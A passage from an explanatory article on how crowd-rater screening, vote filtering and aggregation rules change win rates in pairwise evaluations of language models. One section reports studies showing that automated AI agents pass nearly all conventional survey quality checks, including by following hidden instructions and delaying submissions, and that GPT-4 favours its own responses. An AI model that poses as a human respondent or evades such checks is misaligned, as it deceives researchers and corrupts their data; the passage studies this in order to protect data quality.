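Practice comparisons with feedback do more, because the rater applies the instructions and learns what went wrong. Sehgal and colleagues gave similar practice in a separate survey, where about 2,000 workers had to report how many statements in a list were true without revealing which ones. Each worker first completed an example, and those who got it wrong reviewed the instructions and tried again. Feedback works well for a rule like this, but less well when the skill is hard to acquire. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano,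 Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026), a study of whether crowd workers can spot manipulated videos, cites a meta-analysis in which brief training or feedback produced only modest gains. The drawback of feedback on matters of taste is that it teaches raters to vote as the evaluator would.

### Checks during the work

An attention check only tests whether the rater is reading. In a pairwise task, one comparison might contain this line:

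> To show that you are reading, please choose Response 2 here, whatever you think of the two responses.

Evaluators need both attention and comprehension checks, and can't infer from a high pass rate on one that the other is unnecessary. A rater who reads every word will pass an attention check even if they wrongly believe that the task is about style. Understanding the instructions perfectly doesn't prevent a rater from getting bored and failing an attention check twenty minutes later.

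Attention checks also misclassify some participants. According to Prolific's *Failed attention checks*, honest participants may fail a check that looks like all the questions around it, because people skip text that seems unnecessary. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gordon and Cozzolino (2024) found that every type of attention check they tried was related to measured attention, but the most common type separated attentive from inattentive participants very poorly.

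Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023) warn in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* that existing checks can bias results. They propose giving everyone the same short passage before the experiment, followed by factual questions about it. An evaluator could do this before the first comparison, so that the models' responses can't affect who passes. The evaluator could then report the win rate for all raters and for those who answered correctly.

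Comparisons with known answers are harder to recognise than an explicit instruction, and they test a little judgment as well as attention. In *Assessing top-k preferences*, an older study of search results, Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) had Mechanical Turk workers choose the better of two passages as an answer to a question. Workers needed at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Each set mixed ten real comparisons with three that paired a plausible passage with an irrelevant one. If a worker got any of the three wrong, the researchers discarded the whole set and barred the worker from further work, but still paid them.

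A worker who clicks at random gets all three right one time in eight, so this rule removes about 88% of random sets. But the questions have to be easy so that the evaluator can be sure of the answers, and a worker who can reject an irrelevant passage may still be unable to choose between two good ones. Clarke and colleagues also judged the passages themselves. Their top answer matched the crowd's for only 63 of 173 questions (36%), though it was among the crowd's top five for 82%. Crowd workers seemed to prefer shorter, more direct answers, perhaps partly because the instructions told them to break ties by choosing the passage with the least extraneous information.

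A minimum completion time catches raters who can't have read the material. Gienapp and colleagues rejected any questionnaire completed in less than ten minutes and gave it to other workers. With 15 comparisons per questionnaire, that works out to 20 seconds per response, enough for a fast reader to get through about half of an average one, so the limit excluded only extreme skimmers. It could not catch a worker who clicked through quickly and left the page open before submitting. A maximum time would be less useful, since a slow rater may be careful, distracted or tired.

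Evaluators are partly responsible for raters' tiredness, because they decide how long each assignment is. Soprano and colleagues ran a pilot with eight videos per assignment and found signs that longer assignments led workers to miss more manipulations, so they cut the assignments to four videos.

Repeated comparisons catch raters who vote at random, but not those who make the same mistake each time. Liu and colleagues repeated 5% of their samples. They had 167 raters and 1,820 samples, each judged by three raters, so the average rater judged about 33 samples and saw fewer than two repeats. Each repeat involved ranking six summaries, which is more informative than a single vote, but one or two repeats per rater are still only enough to estimate the consistency of the whole group, not to exclude any one rater fairly.

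Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that showing raters their earlier choices and asking them to confirm or explain them doesn't work well as a check. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, people missed 91% of the swaps, so a rater may accept or defend a choice they never made.

### Reminders when agreement falls

Liu and colleagues also monitored agreement during the work, calculating alpha after every 20 completed samples and sending raters "recalibration reminders" whenever it fell below 0.70. They excluded raters whose judgments had a correlation below 0.60 with those of the other raters. In the remaining data, alpha ranged from 0.70 to 0.84 across the five datasets and four qualities. Those values are for the scores from 1 to 5, but the win rates come from the overall rankings, where agreement may have been higher or lower.

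Such reminders can make the votes less independent, depending on how raters respond. If a rater rereads the definition of faithfulness and applies it more carefully, agreement rises for a good reason. But raters also learn from a reminder that they disagree too much, and a rater who fears exclusion has a motive to guess what the others will choose.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer X's response in every comparison. With votes recorded by position, alpha is then 0.16. If the reminders lead raters, in half of their comparisons, to vote for the response they expect to be popular, and they guess correctly, X's share of the votes rises to 85% and alpha to 0.49. Both increases occur without any rater seeing another's vote or changing their mind about the responses.

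Guessing is hard when six unlabelled summaries appear in random order, so the effect in this study may have been small. Even so, an alpha of at least 0.70 partly results from the reminders and exclusions, so it is weak evidence that the raters would have agreed without them. An evaluator could measure the effect by sending reminders to a random half of the raters and comparing the two halves' win rates.

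### How careless votes dilute a win rate

Checks never catch everyone, and the random votes that remain pull the win rate towards 50%, as described earlier. If a share g of all votes is random and attentive raters prefer X at a rate of w, then

reported win rate = (1 − g)w + g/2

With a true win rate of 70% and 20% random votes, X's reported win rate is 0.8 × 70% + 10% = 66%.

Random votes reduce agreement more than they change the win rate, because two votes show real agreement only if both raters were attentive. If a fraction g of votes is random, alpha by position is multiplied by (1 − g)². When 20% of votes are random, this factor is 0.64, so alpha falls by 36% while the win rate moves by four points.

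Easy comparisons with known answers allow a rough correction. Random voters get half of them wrong, so if raters miss 10%, about 20% of votes are probably random. Solving the formula for w then gives (66% − 10%) / 0.8 = 70%. This overcorrects if attentive raters sometimes miss these comparisons too.

Removing careless raters is more direct. If a study used Clarke and colleagues' rule, random clickers produced 20% of the sets, and attentive workers always passed, screening would reduce random votes to about 3% of those remaining. X's win rate would rise from 66% to 69.4%.

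The same formula applies to raters who always pick one side, but only if the evaluator shuffles the sides. If 20% of votes come from raters who always choose the left, X's win rate is 76% when X is always on the left and 56% when it is always on the right.

Real data often show a slight preference for one side. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether raters favoured what they had read last or stronger models had more often written the second response. Showing the responses in strictly random order would have ruled out the second explanation, apart from chance.

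### Removing raters who disagree

Removing a rater who fails a fair check is uncontroversial. It is more questionable to remove raters because they disagree with the others, though this is common and raises agreement substantially.

Alsarem, Portier and colleagues (2015), in *Ranking Entities in the Age of Two Webs*, paid crowd workers to grade how relevant certain entities on a web page were to a search. Ten workers did each task. The researchers required workers to have a good record on earlier tasks and to spend at least ten seconds before answering, but alpha was still only 0.22. They considered this too low, so they removed every worker who had disagreed with the majority in more than 41.2% of cases, and alpha rose to 0.46. This left about a third of the tasks with fewer than five workers.

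The same thing happens with raters A, B and C. C is in the minority in three of the ten comparisons, while A and B are each in the minority in one. If the evaluator removes C, alpha doubles from 0.275 to 0.55, and X's share of the votes rises from 66.7% to 70%.

Some evaluators remove individual votes. For each response, *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept only the three helpfulness scores that agreed most closely. It also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, and excluded about half of all annotations in total.

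For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers again kept the three most similar votes, then dropped the whole comparison if those votes were more than two points apart. For example, if the votes were −3, −1, 2 and 3, they dropped the −3 and then the comparison, because −1 and 3 are four points apart. This rule removed 10% of comparisons. They then excluded another 22% because the average vote rounded to zero.

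| Study | What the researchers removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsarem and colleagues | Workers who often opposed the majority | Alpha | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Gienapp and colleagues | About a quarter of workers, those with the lowest estimated competence | Alpha | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| *HelpSteer2* | Outlying scores and raters with low agreement | Weighted kappa | 0.465 | 0.706 |
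| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Outlying votes and comparisons with a wide spread | Weighted kappa | 0.489 | 0.843 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Also comparisons averaging about zero | Weighted kappa | 0.489 | 0.878 |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* used much the same filter on votes from over 6,400 people, and weighted kappa after filtering was 0.890. The researchers attribute this agreement to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the removal of outlying votes.

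These values after filtering are nearly useless as evidence of reliability, because the filtering rules select for agreement. If five raters chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three votes would match, so an evaluator who kept only the three most similar votes would always find perfect agreement.

Random votes on the scale used for *HelpSteer2-Preference* would give almost as high a weighted kappa. If three people chose among its six answers at random, 60 of the 216 possible combinations would be within the two-point limit. Among those 60, weighted kappa is 0.83 if the step from −1 to 1 counts as two points, or 0.76 if it counts as one. The value for *HelpSteer2-Preference* at this stage was 0.843.

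Their raters clearly weren't voting at random. Kappa was 0.489 before any filtering, and the limit removed only 10% of the comparisons, whereas it would remove 72% of random triples. But an evaluator who publishes only the final kappa leaves out the evidence for this, which is the original kappa and the share of data removed.

The researchers wanted data for training reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. Dropping unclear cases is reasonable for that purpose but riskier for a win rate, because it removes the comparisons where the models are hardest to separate. If an evaluator drops the five comparisons on which A, B and C disagreed, alpha by position becomes 1 and X wins four of the remaining five, so X's majority win rate rises from 70% to 80%.

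Dissent is some evidence of carelessness, because random clickers disagree with other raters more often than careful raters do. But careful raters greatly outnumber random clickers. Suppose 80% of the pool prefers the same response in each comparison, and panels have three raters. The other two will outvote a careful rater 16% of the time and a random clicker 34% of the time. If the evaluator removes everyone who is outvoted at least three times in ten comparisons, this will remove 72% of the random clickers and 21% of the careful raters. If one rater in ten clicks at random, most of the people removed will be careful raters. With 100 comparisons per rater, the two groups would be much easier to separate, but raters with unusual tastes would still look careless.

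It is circular for an evaluator to use agreement to choose the raters and then cite agreement as proof that they were good. Fixing the exclusion rules before looking at the votes solves part of this problem. Otherwise, even a well-intentioned evaluator may try several cutoffs and settle on the one that produces a respectable alpha or the expected winner. A threshold as precise as 41.2% was presumably chosen after looking at the data.

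A rule that removes dissenters is circular even if the evaluator sets it in advance, because removing them automatically raises agreement. The rules should therefore also depend on something other than agreement, such as known answers, reading time or a comprehension check. If an evaluator does use disagreement, it is fairer to choose the raters on one half of the comparisons and calculate alpha on the other half. This avoids the automatic rise in alpha but still excludes minority tastes, so readers also need the win rate and alpha from before the exclusions.

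### Raters who use AI, and automated respondents

A rater can also paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its choice. Unlike random votes, these votes needn't pull the win rate towards 50%, because the chatbot may consistently favour one model's style. If 20% of votes come from chatbots and people prefer X 70% of the time, X's reported win rate can be anywhere from 56% to 76%. Randomising which side each response appears on doesn't help, because the chatbot can favour the same model's style on either side. The chatbot may also be one of the models being compared, or closely related to one, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that GPT-4, for example, tends to prefer its own responses.

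Chatbot votes can also look better than human ones. Raters who consult the same chatbot will often agree with one another, which can raise alpha and keep them from being removed under any rule that excludes dissenters. If two of the three raters on a panel do this, the evaluator may exclude the one who read the responses. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds had seen answers written by language models. About a third of those 44 had noticed suspicious similarity between workers. Unlike free-text answers, votes are clicks and have no writing style to examine.

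The best evidence on how often workers do this comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who could see the ChatGPT conversations that workers had during a task. Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for help at least once, but it helped with only 1.0% of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those. About half of the submissions with AI help involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover. Even when the instructions visibly banned AI, researchers paid the worker in all 60 cases where they had made a payment decision.

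At 1%, even a chatbot that always chose the same model would move a win rate of 70% by less than one point. The true figure could be higher, because many workers used other AI services that the researchers couldn't observe. It could be lower for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

The choice of platform seems to matter a lot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with a total of 250 people and found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. The surveys were small and involved written answers, so 80% is a poor estimate of AI use in pairwise voting, but it still justifies caution about Mechanical Turk.

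Fully automated respondents are a separate threat. Westwood (2025) describes building one in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. It evaded detection, and its answers were as coherent and plausible as a person's. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, concludes that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. An agent can follow a hidden instruction, explain the task correctly and wait ten minutes before submitting.

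*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) points out that such agents can be possible without being common, and looked for them in surveys from 13 companies. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests that they came from old-fashioned scripts, since chatbots that the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

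Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for Prolific or have advised it, argued in a reply that Westwood's original paper overstates the danger and confuses different risks. Another 2026 study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher rates, with between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failing its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Failing doesn't prove automation, since online participants may be less attentive than people in a room with a researcher. The Prolific study also recruited only people with high approval ratings, so its results are weaker evidence about loosely screened pools. Even so, the gap between the two studies is too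 large for an evaluator to assume that the lower figure applies to their own raters.

Attention checks that are easier for people than for machines are still useful. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of AI agents. That gap may not last long, and the check doesn't stop a person from watching the video and then asking a chatbot how to vote.

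For that problem, a worker's record across many tasks is more informative than any single check. The rate of AI help that Sehgal and colleagues observed falls from 1.0% to 0.4% when the 21 heaviest users are excluded. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a first study, then inviting only the participants who gave high-quality data back for the main one. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring workers by how much information their answers add to what language models would have supplied. This would penalise people who copy a chatbot, but also give low scores to honest raters who happened to agree with one.

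## How the rule for combining votes changes the win rate

After deciding which votes to keep, an evaluator has to choose a rule for combining them into a win rate. Four reasonable rules give model X win rates from 65% to 80% on the ten comparisons in the first section.

| Rule | Calculation | X's win rate | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 20 of 30 votes | 66.7% | How often a random rater prefers X's response |
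| Majority | 7 of 10 comparisons | 70% | How often most of a three-person panel prefers X's response |
| Unanimous only | 4 of 5 unanimous comparisons | 80% | How often X wins when three raters all agree |
| Splits as ties | (4 + 5 × ½) / 10 | 65% | How often X wins unanimously, with half credit whenever raters disagree |

The vote-share win rate equals the average of the three raters' own win rates for X, which are 80%, 60% and 60%. It estimates the same quantity as the win rate from an open arena that collects one vote per comparison. All four rules give the same result when each comparison has a single vote, so the choice of rule matters only for panels.

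A majority vote produces one winner per comparison, which is convenient for a developer who wants to read through X's losses. But a single vote can decide a comparison. If rater B had chosen X in comparison 8, X's majority win rate would have risen by ten percentage points and its vote share by only 3.3.

### How majorities magnify a lead

Suppose each rater independently prefers X with probability p on every comparison. X wins a panel of three if all three raters choose it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives

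majority win rate = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.6 this is 0.648, so a 60% preference becomes a win rate of about 65%. Larger panels magnify the lead further.

| Share of raters who prefer X | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |

The expected vote share is the same for any panel size, but the majority win rate can change with panel size, so majority win rates from panels of different sizes are not comparable. A model with a 73% majority win rate from panels of nine may be no more popular than one with 65% from panels of three.

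Rules based on unanimity depend even more on panel size. At p = 0.6, three raters all choose X in 21.6% of comparisons and all choose Y in 6.4%. Counting only unanimous comparisons gives X a win rate of 77%, while counting split votes as ties gives 58%. With nine raters, only about 1% of comparisons are unanimous, and the two figures become 97% and 50.5%, both hard to defend as summaries of a 60% preference.

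The size of the magnification also depends on how much raters agree, even when the vote share stays the same. In the two evaluations described earlier where X's vote share is 60%, raters split 60 to 40 on every comparison in one and agree completely in the other. With panels of three, X's majority win rate is 65% in the first and 60% in the second.

### Whether the magnified figure is the right one

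If dissenting votes are errors, majority voting makes the win rate more accurate by magnifying the leading model's margin. Suppose X's response is better in 70% of comparisons, and each rater independently recognises the better response 80% of the time. X's expected vote share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, regardless of the number of raters, because errors pull it toward 50% just as careless votes do. A majority of three picks the better response 89.6% of the time, which raises X's win rate to 66%. A majority of nine raises it to 69%, close to the true 70%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem applied to each comparison, and it holds only under the premises discussed earlier, above all that raters are usually right and make their errors independently.

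When raters disagree because their tastes differ, majority voting misleads by exaggerating the preference for the more popular system. Suppose the responses are poems, and 60% of readers prefer X's poem on every prompt. Majority votes from panels of nine would give X a win rate of 73%, and very large panels would give it nearly 100%. Someone might wrongly conclude that almost everyone prefers X, when 40% of readers prefer the other poem.

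Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, object to majority voting because the votes it discards always come from people with the less popular opinion and so are not a random sample. They compare this to running a survey and then describing the whole population by its most common answer.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues also expected majority voting to inflate any bias that raters share, and the arithmetic above supports this for pairwise votes. If two models are equally good but a taste for long answers gives X 55% of the votes, majority voting by panels of nine will give X a 62% win rate. To test this, they simulated 100 raters judging 512 items, some of which had an irrelevant feature that raters tended to mark down. Labels from three-vote majorities generally showed more of this bias than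 ratings built from pairwise comparisons. But the majority labels came from judging items one at a time, so the simulation changed both the task and the aggregation rule, and it can't show how much of the extra bias came from the majority vote.

Raters can split the same way because some made mistakes or because their tastes differ, so the evaluator has to choose a rule based on the question. Majority voting suits questions with a correct answer that most raters can find, such as which summary names the right winner of a match. For "which response do you prefer?", vote share is the better default. The question "which response is better overall?" involves both correctness and taste, so reporting the win rate under both rules seems sensible.

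Liu and colleagues combined votes differently for crowd raters and AI judges in the same paper. For the crowd, they recorded which of two summaries each rater ranked higher and averaged these results over raters and samples, which amounts to vote share. For the AI judges, they first averaged the judges' ranks for each summary and then counted how often the human summary had the better average. Human summaries won 66% to 90% of the time with the crowd and 70% to 95% with the AI judges.

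The researchers suggest that the AI judges' results were more decisive because the judges applied the criteria more uniformly. The rule for combining votes could also explain the difference. If votes were independent, a majority of three would turn 66% into 73% and 90% into 97%, a bigger change than the one they found. The real effect may be smaller, because averaging ranks differs slightly from majority voting and AI judges probably share many errors. The AI judges also covered 11,499 samples, while the crowd covered only 1,820. Averaging the AI judges' individual win rates on the crowd's samples would show how much of the gap remains.

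Averaging ranks can reverse a majority vote. Suppose two judges rank the human summary first of six and a model's summary second, while a third ranks the model's first and the human one last. The human summary wins by two votes to one, but the model's has the better average rank, 1.7 against 2.7. The reversal is an advantage if the third judge has found a serious error in the human summary. However, a gap of five places may only mean that the other four summaries fell in between.

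### When the rules name different winners

In the examples so far, the rule changes the size of X's lead, but it can also change who leads. Suppose that of 100 comparisons, 60 split 2–1 for X and 40 are unanimous for Y. Under majority vote, X wins 60% of comparisons. But X gets 2 × 60 = 120 of the 300 votes, so its vote share is 40%. Counting splits as ties gives X 30%, and counting only unanimous comparisons gives it 0%.

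X wins more comparisons than Y, but its wins are narrow and Y's are wide, much as a party can win most districts in an election with a minority of the votes. If the one rater who voted for Y in each of X's 60 wins missed a factual error in Y's response, X deserves its majority win. But a developer who wants to please as many people as possible should choose Y if those raters preferred its response.

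Real votes are rarely this tidy. In a more realistic version, 70% of the pool prefers X on 60 of the comparisons and everyone prefers Y on the other 40. X's expected vote share is then 42%. Its expected majority win rate is 47% with three raters per comparison, just over 50% with five and 54% with nine, so the winner by majority depends on the number of raters.

Chua and colleagues found a similar reversal in their Malaysian study, which let people accept several responses to the same prompt. When the researchers kept one winner per prompt, the response in position A won far more prompts than B. But B received the most acceptances in total, with 220 against 212 for A and 193 for C. Ties may explain part of A's lead in prompts won, because the researchers describe the tie-break only as arbitrary or dependent on the implementation. If ties went to the first response listed, A would have won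 every tie it was part of.

### What to do with ties

When raters can vote for a tie, the evaluator can drop those votes, count each as half a win for each model, or count them as a win for neither. Suppose again that the outvoted rater in each of comparisons 5 to 9 had chosen a tie. There would then be 18 votes for X, seven for Y and five ties.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | X's vote share |
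|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 18 / 25 | 72% |
| Split them | (18 + 2.5) / 30 | 68.3% |
| Count them for neither model | 18 / 30 | 60% |
| Force a choice instead | (18 to 23) / 30 | 60% to 76.7% |

The result of a forced choice depends on how undecided raters choose. If they choose at random, X's expected win rate is 68.3%, the same as when ties are split, but with more random variation.

Splitting ties makes the two models' win rates add up to 100%, but it hides how often raters saw a difference. A model with 55 wins and 45 losses has a win rate of 55%, and so does a model with 10 wins, 90 ties and no losses. Dropping the ties gives the second model 100%, which exaggerates a difference that raters noticed in only one comparison out of ten. Counting ties as wins for neither model gives it 10%, which looks like a heavy defeat unless the reader also sees that the other model won no comparisons.

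With two models, the choice between dropping ties and splitting them never changes which one is ahead, because both models lose or gain the same amount. Dropping ties moves the win rate further from 50%. With more than two models, the choice can change their order, since some models tie more often than others.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for dropping ties. The study used three sets of votes from Arena, in which roughly 30% to 40% of contests were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. The researchers instead left the ratings unchanged after a draw and tested how well they predicted later contests. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy rose by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system, even though the contests to predict still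 included draws. Leaving out the same number of contests at random made almost no difference.

Tang and colleagues also found that draws were 37% more likely for prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as the easiest and 35% more likely for those it rated as the most objective. The size of the gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, although draws should have been much more common between models with similar ratings if a draw meant that the models were equally good. A draw often seems to mean that the prompt was easy enough for both models.

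This is a reasonable argument for leaving ties out of a rating, though the gain in accuracy is small. It is a weaker argument for leaving them out of a win rate. If a third of users' requests are so easy that either model will do, someone choosing between the models would want to know that, and a win rate without ties doesn't show it.

### Two protocols from 2026

Panels create another kind of tie, when raters disagree and no answer has a majority. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested whether AI systems could ask the kinds of questions that US Supreme Court justices ask. Law students and graduate researchers in AI and law saw two possible questions, chose the more realistic one, or marked the pair as a tie or both as bad. When several raters judged the same pair, the researchers combined their votes as follows:

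- If everyone agreed, that answer stood.
- If anyone marked both questions as bad, the result was "bad".
- If some raters chose a tie and the others all preferred the same question, that question won.
- If raters preferred different questions, the result was a disagreement, which later counted as a tie.

Under this protocol, a preference overrides a tie vote, which makes sense if the rater who voted for the tie had no strong view. Opposed preferences count as a tie, which makes sense with two raters but discards information with more, since even a four-to-one vote would count as a tie. Nobody could vote for a tie in the ten comparisons, so the protocol is the same as counting every split as a tie, and gives X a win rate of 65%.

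In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five people with counselling training or experience compared pairs of responses to someone in distress. Each person voted for one of the responses or a tie. An option needed at least three of the five votes to become the final result, and a 2–2–1 split counted as a tie.

The two protocols often give different results for the same five votes. The table also shows X's share of the votes, with ties split, and the result under a simple plurality, in which the model with more votes wins.

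| Votes for X / tie / Y | Emotional-support protocol | Moot-court protocol | Plurality | X's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 / 1 | X | Tie | X | 80% |
| 2 / 3 / 0 | Tie | X | X | 70% |
| 2 / 2 / 1 | Tie | Tie | X | 60% |
| 2 / 1 / 2 | Tie | Tie | Tie | 50% |

Requiring a strict majority guards against declaring a winner on one or two votes, but it produces many ties. Suppose 40% of a pool prefers X, 30% prefers Y and 30% sees a tie. Five raters will split 2–2–1 about 36% of the time, leaving no majority, and at least three will choose a tie another 16% of the time. The panel therefore reports ties in 52% of comparisons, although only 30% of individual raters saw one.

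Panels with an even number of raters have a similar problem when no rater votes for a tie, because four raters can still split 2–2. If the evaluator counts such a split as half a win for each side, adding a fourth rater to a panel of three raises the cost without changing the expected win rate. At p = 0.6, for example, the expected win rate is 64.8% for both panel sizes.

### Strict and weighted win rates

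The moot-court study reports two versions of each win rate. The strict version divides a system's wins by all 152 of its matches. The weighted version also adds half a win for each tie, counting disagreements as ties. Matches in which both questions were bad count toward the total but add nothing to either side's wins, so the weighted win rates average 42% rather than 50% across the eight AI systems and the real justices' questions.

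A weighted win rate below 50% therefore does not necessarily mean that a model lost more matches than it won. The prompt-only version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a weighted win rate of 49.3%, although it won 62 matches and lost 41. The treatment of ties and bad pairs also affects whether it ranks above the prompt-only version of GPT-4o, which won 62 matches and lost 46.

| Calculation | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
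|---|---|---|
| Wins / all matches (strict) | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Ties worth half, all matches (weighted) | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| Ties worth half, bad pairs dropped | 55.8% | 58.1% |
| Wins and losses only | 57.4% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o leads on the weighted figure because it had fewer bad pairs, 13 compared with 23. This counts in its favour if bad questions would harm users, but a pair was bad only if both questions were bad, so the count also depends on the opponent. None of these gaps is large enough to show that one system is better.

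Counting disagreements as ties also merges cases where the raters found the two questions equally realistic with cases where they preferred different ones. In this study, 38% of the ties were disagreements. For the real justices' questions, the share was two thirds (22 of 33). A reader who sees only the total number of ties can't tell how many were disagreements.

In the emotional-support study, the choice of calculation makes a bigger difference. Overall, the researchers' model won 48.5% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, tied 35.2% and lost 16.3%. Its win rate is 48.5% if ties stay in the total but count for neither side, 66.1% if each tie counts as half a win, and 74.8% if ties are excluded. Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing the percentages of wins, ties and losses instead of a single win rate.

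### From pairs of models to a leaderboard

With more than two models, the evaluator also has to combine results against different opponents. A common method is to average each model's win rates. Suppose X beats Y in 55% of comparisons, X beats Z in 60%, and Y beats Z in 80%. X's average is 57.5% and Y's is 62.5%, so Y ranks first even though X beats it head to head. Without Z, X would rank first.

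*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) contrasts this average with a count of pairwise majorities, which depends only on the number of tasks where one model ranks at least as high as another. Adding or removing other models can't change the result for those two. But pairwise majorities can form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, and then there is no ranking to report.

The Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses behaves more like the average. *Differential Voting* (2026) explains that the model favours the majority response when fitted to votes on one fixed comparison. When the votes come from many different contexts, it acts like a Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate points for every rival it outranks. In the reversal case above, a Bradley–Terry fit to all 300 votes would put Y ahead, because Y has 60% of them. It would also put Y first in the three-model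 example if every pair met equally often. The method alone is therefore likely to produce some differences between an arena ranking and a table of majority wins.

### What a paper should state

Readers can recompute a win rate under another rule only if a paper states:

- how many comparisons there were, and how many votes each one received;
- which answers raters could give, including any option for a tie or for two bad responses;
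- how the evaluator combined the votes on each comparison, and what happened when no answer had a majority;
- the number of wins, losses, ties and excluded comparisons for each pair of models;
- whether ties counted as half, counted for neither model or dropped out of the total;
- how the evaluator averaged over opponents, if there were more than two models.

The most useful addition is the number of comparisons with each split. With three raters and no ties, this takes four numbers. In the ten comparisons, X received three votes in four cases, two votes in three, one vote in two and no votes in one. A reader can use these counts to calculate all four win rates at the start of this section, as well as percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa.

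Some papers already come close. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their benchmark scores, gives its win-rate formula, states that a tie counts as a win for neither agent, and lists the tied pairs (four of 168 on one benchmark and six of 189 on another). It also states that it first rounded scores to three decimals, which creates ties. The moot-court study publishes enough counts to recalculate every figure in the table above, but not the individual votes.

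Zou and colleagues describe their protocol clearly, but their published figure of 48.5% doesn't match it. One verdict per criterion on each of 100 dialogues can only produce whole percentages, and even counting all 500 individual votes would give multiples of 0.2. The calculation must therefore have included some step that the protocol leaves out.

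## Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

Majority voting and vote share weight every rater equally, although some raters are more accurate than others. An evaluator can instead give more weight to raters who seem more accurate, as Gienapp and colleagues did. It is hard to tell which raters are more accurate when nobody knows the right answers.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

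Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where several doctors may write down different answers to the same question about a patient. For pairwise votes, their method has four steps:

1. Guess which response is better in each comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each rater votes for Y when X is better and for X when Y is better.
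3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability that each response is better, so that accurate raters' votes count for more.
4. Recalculate the error rates from those probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

This works because accurate raters agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do, as long as their errors are independent. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, includes the method in its Crowd-Kit software.

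In step 3, a vote from a rater with an error rate of e multiplies the odds in favour of their choice by (1 − e)/e. Suppose that raters A and B each have an error rate of 40% and rater C has one of 10%. In comparison 5 of the invented votes, A and B chose X and C chose Y. A's and B's votes each multiply the odds for X by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or 2.25 together. C's vote multiplies the odds for Y by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the two responses were equally likely to be better before the vote, the odds that Y is better are now 9/2.25, or 4 to 1. That is a probability of 80%, although Y lost the vote two to one.

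The method also accounts for how common each answer is. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two raters put an item in category 1 and a more accurate rater puts it in category 2. The estimated probability that the item belongs in category 2 is 89%, partly because that category is four times as common. If the categories were equally common, it would be 66%.

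The error rates used above for A, B and C were invented, and estimates from the ten comparisons are very different. Counting how often each rater disagrees with the majority gives first estimates of 10%, 10% and 30%. If each rater has a single error rate and both responses start out equally likely to be better, the estimates settle at about 11% for A and B and 37% for C. X then has a 97% chance of being better in comparison 5. This result could easily be wrong if C were a doctor and the disputed prompts were about medicine, but no one could tell from the votes alone.

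### Partial credit and stable rankings

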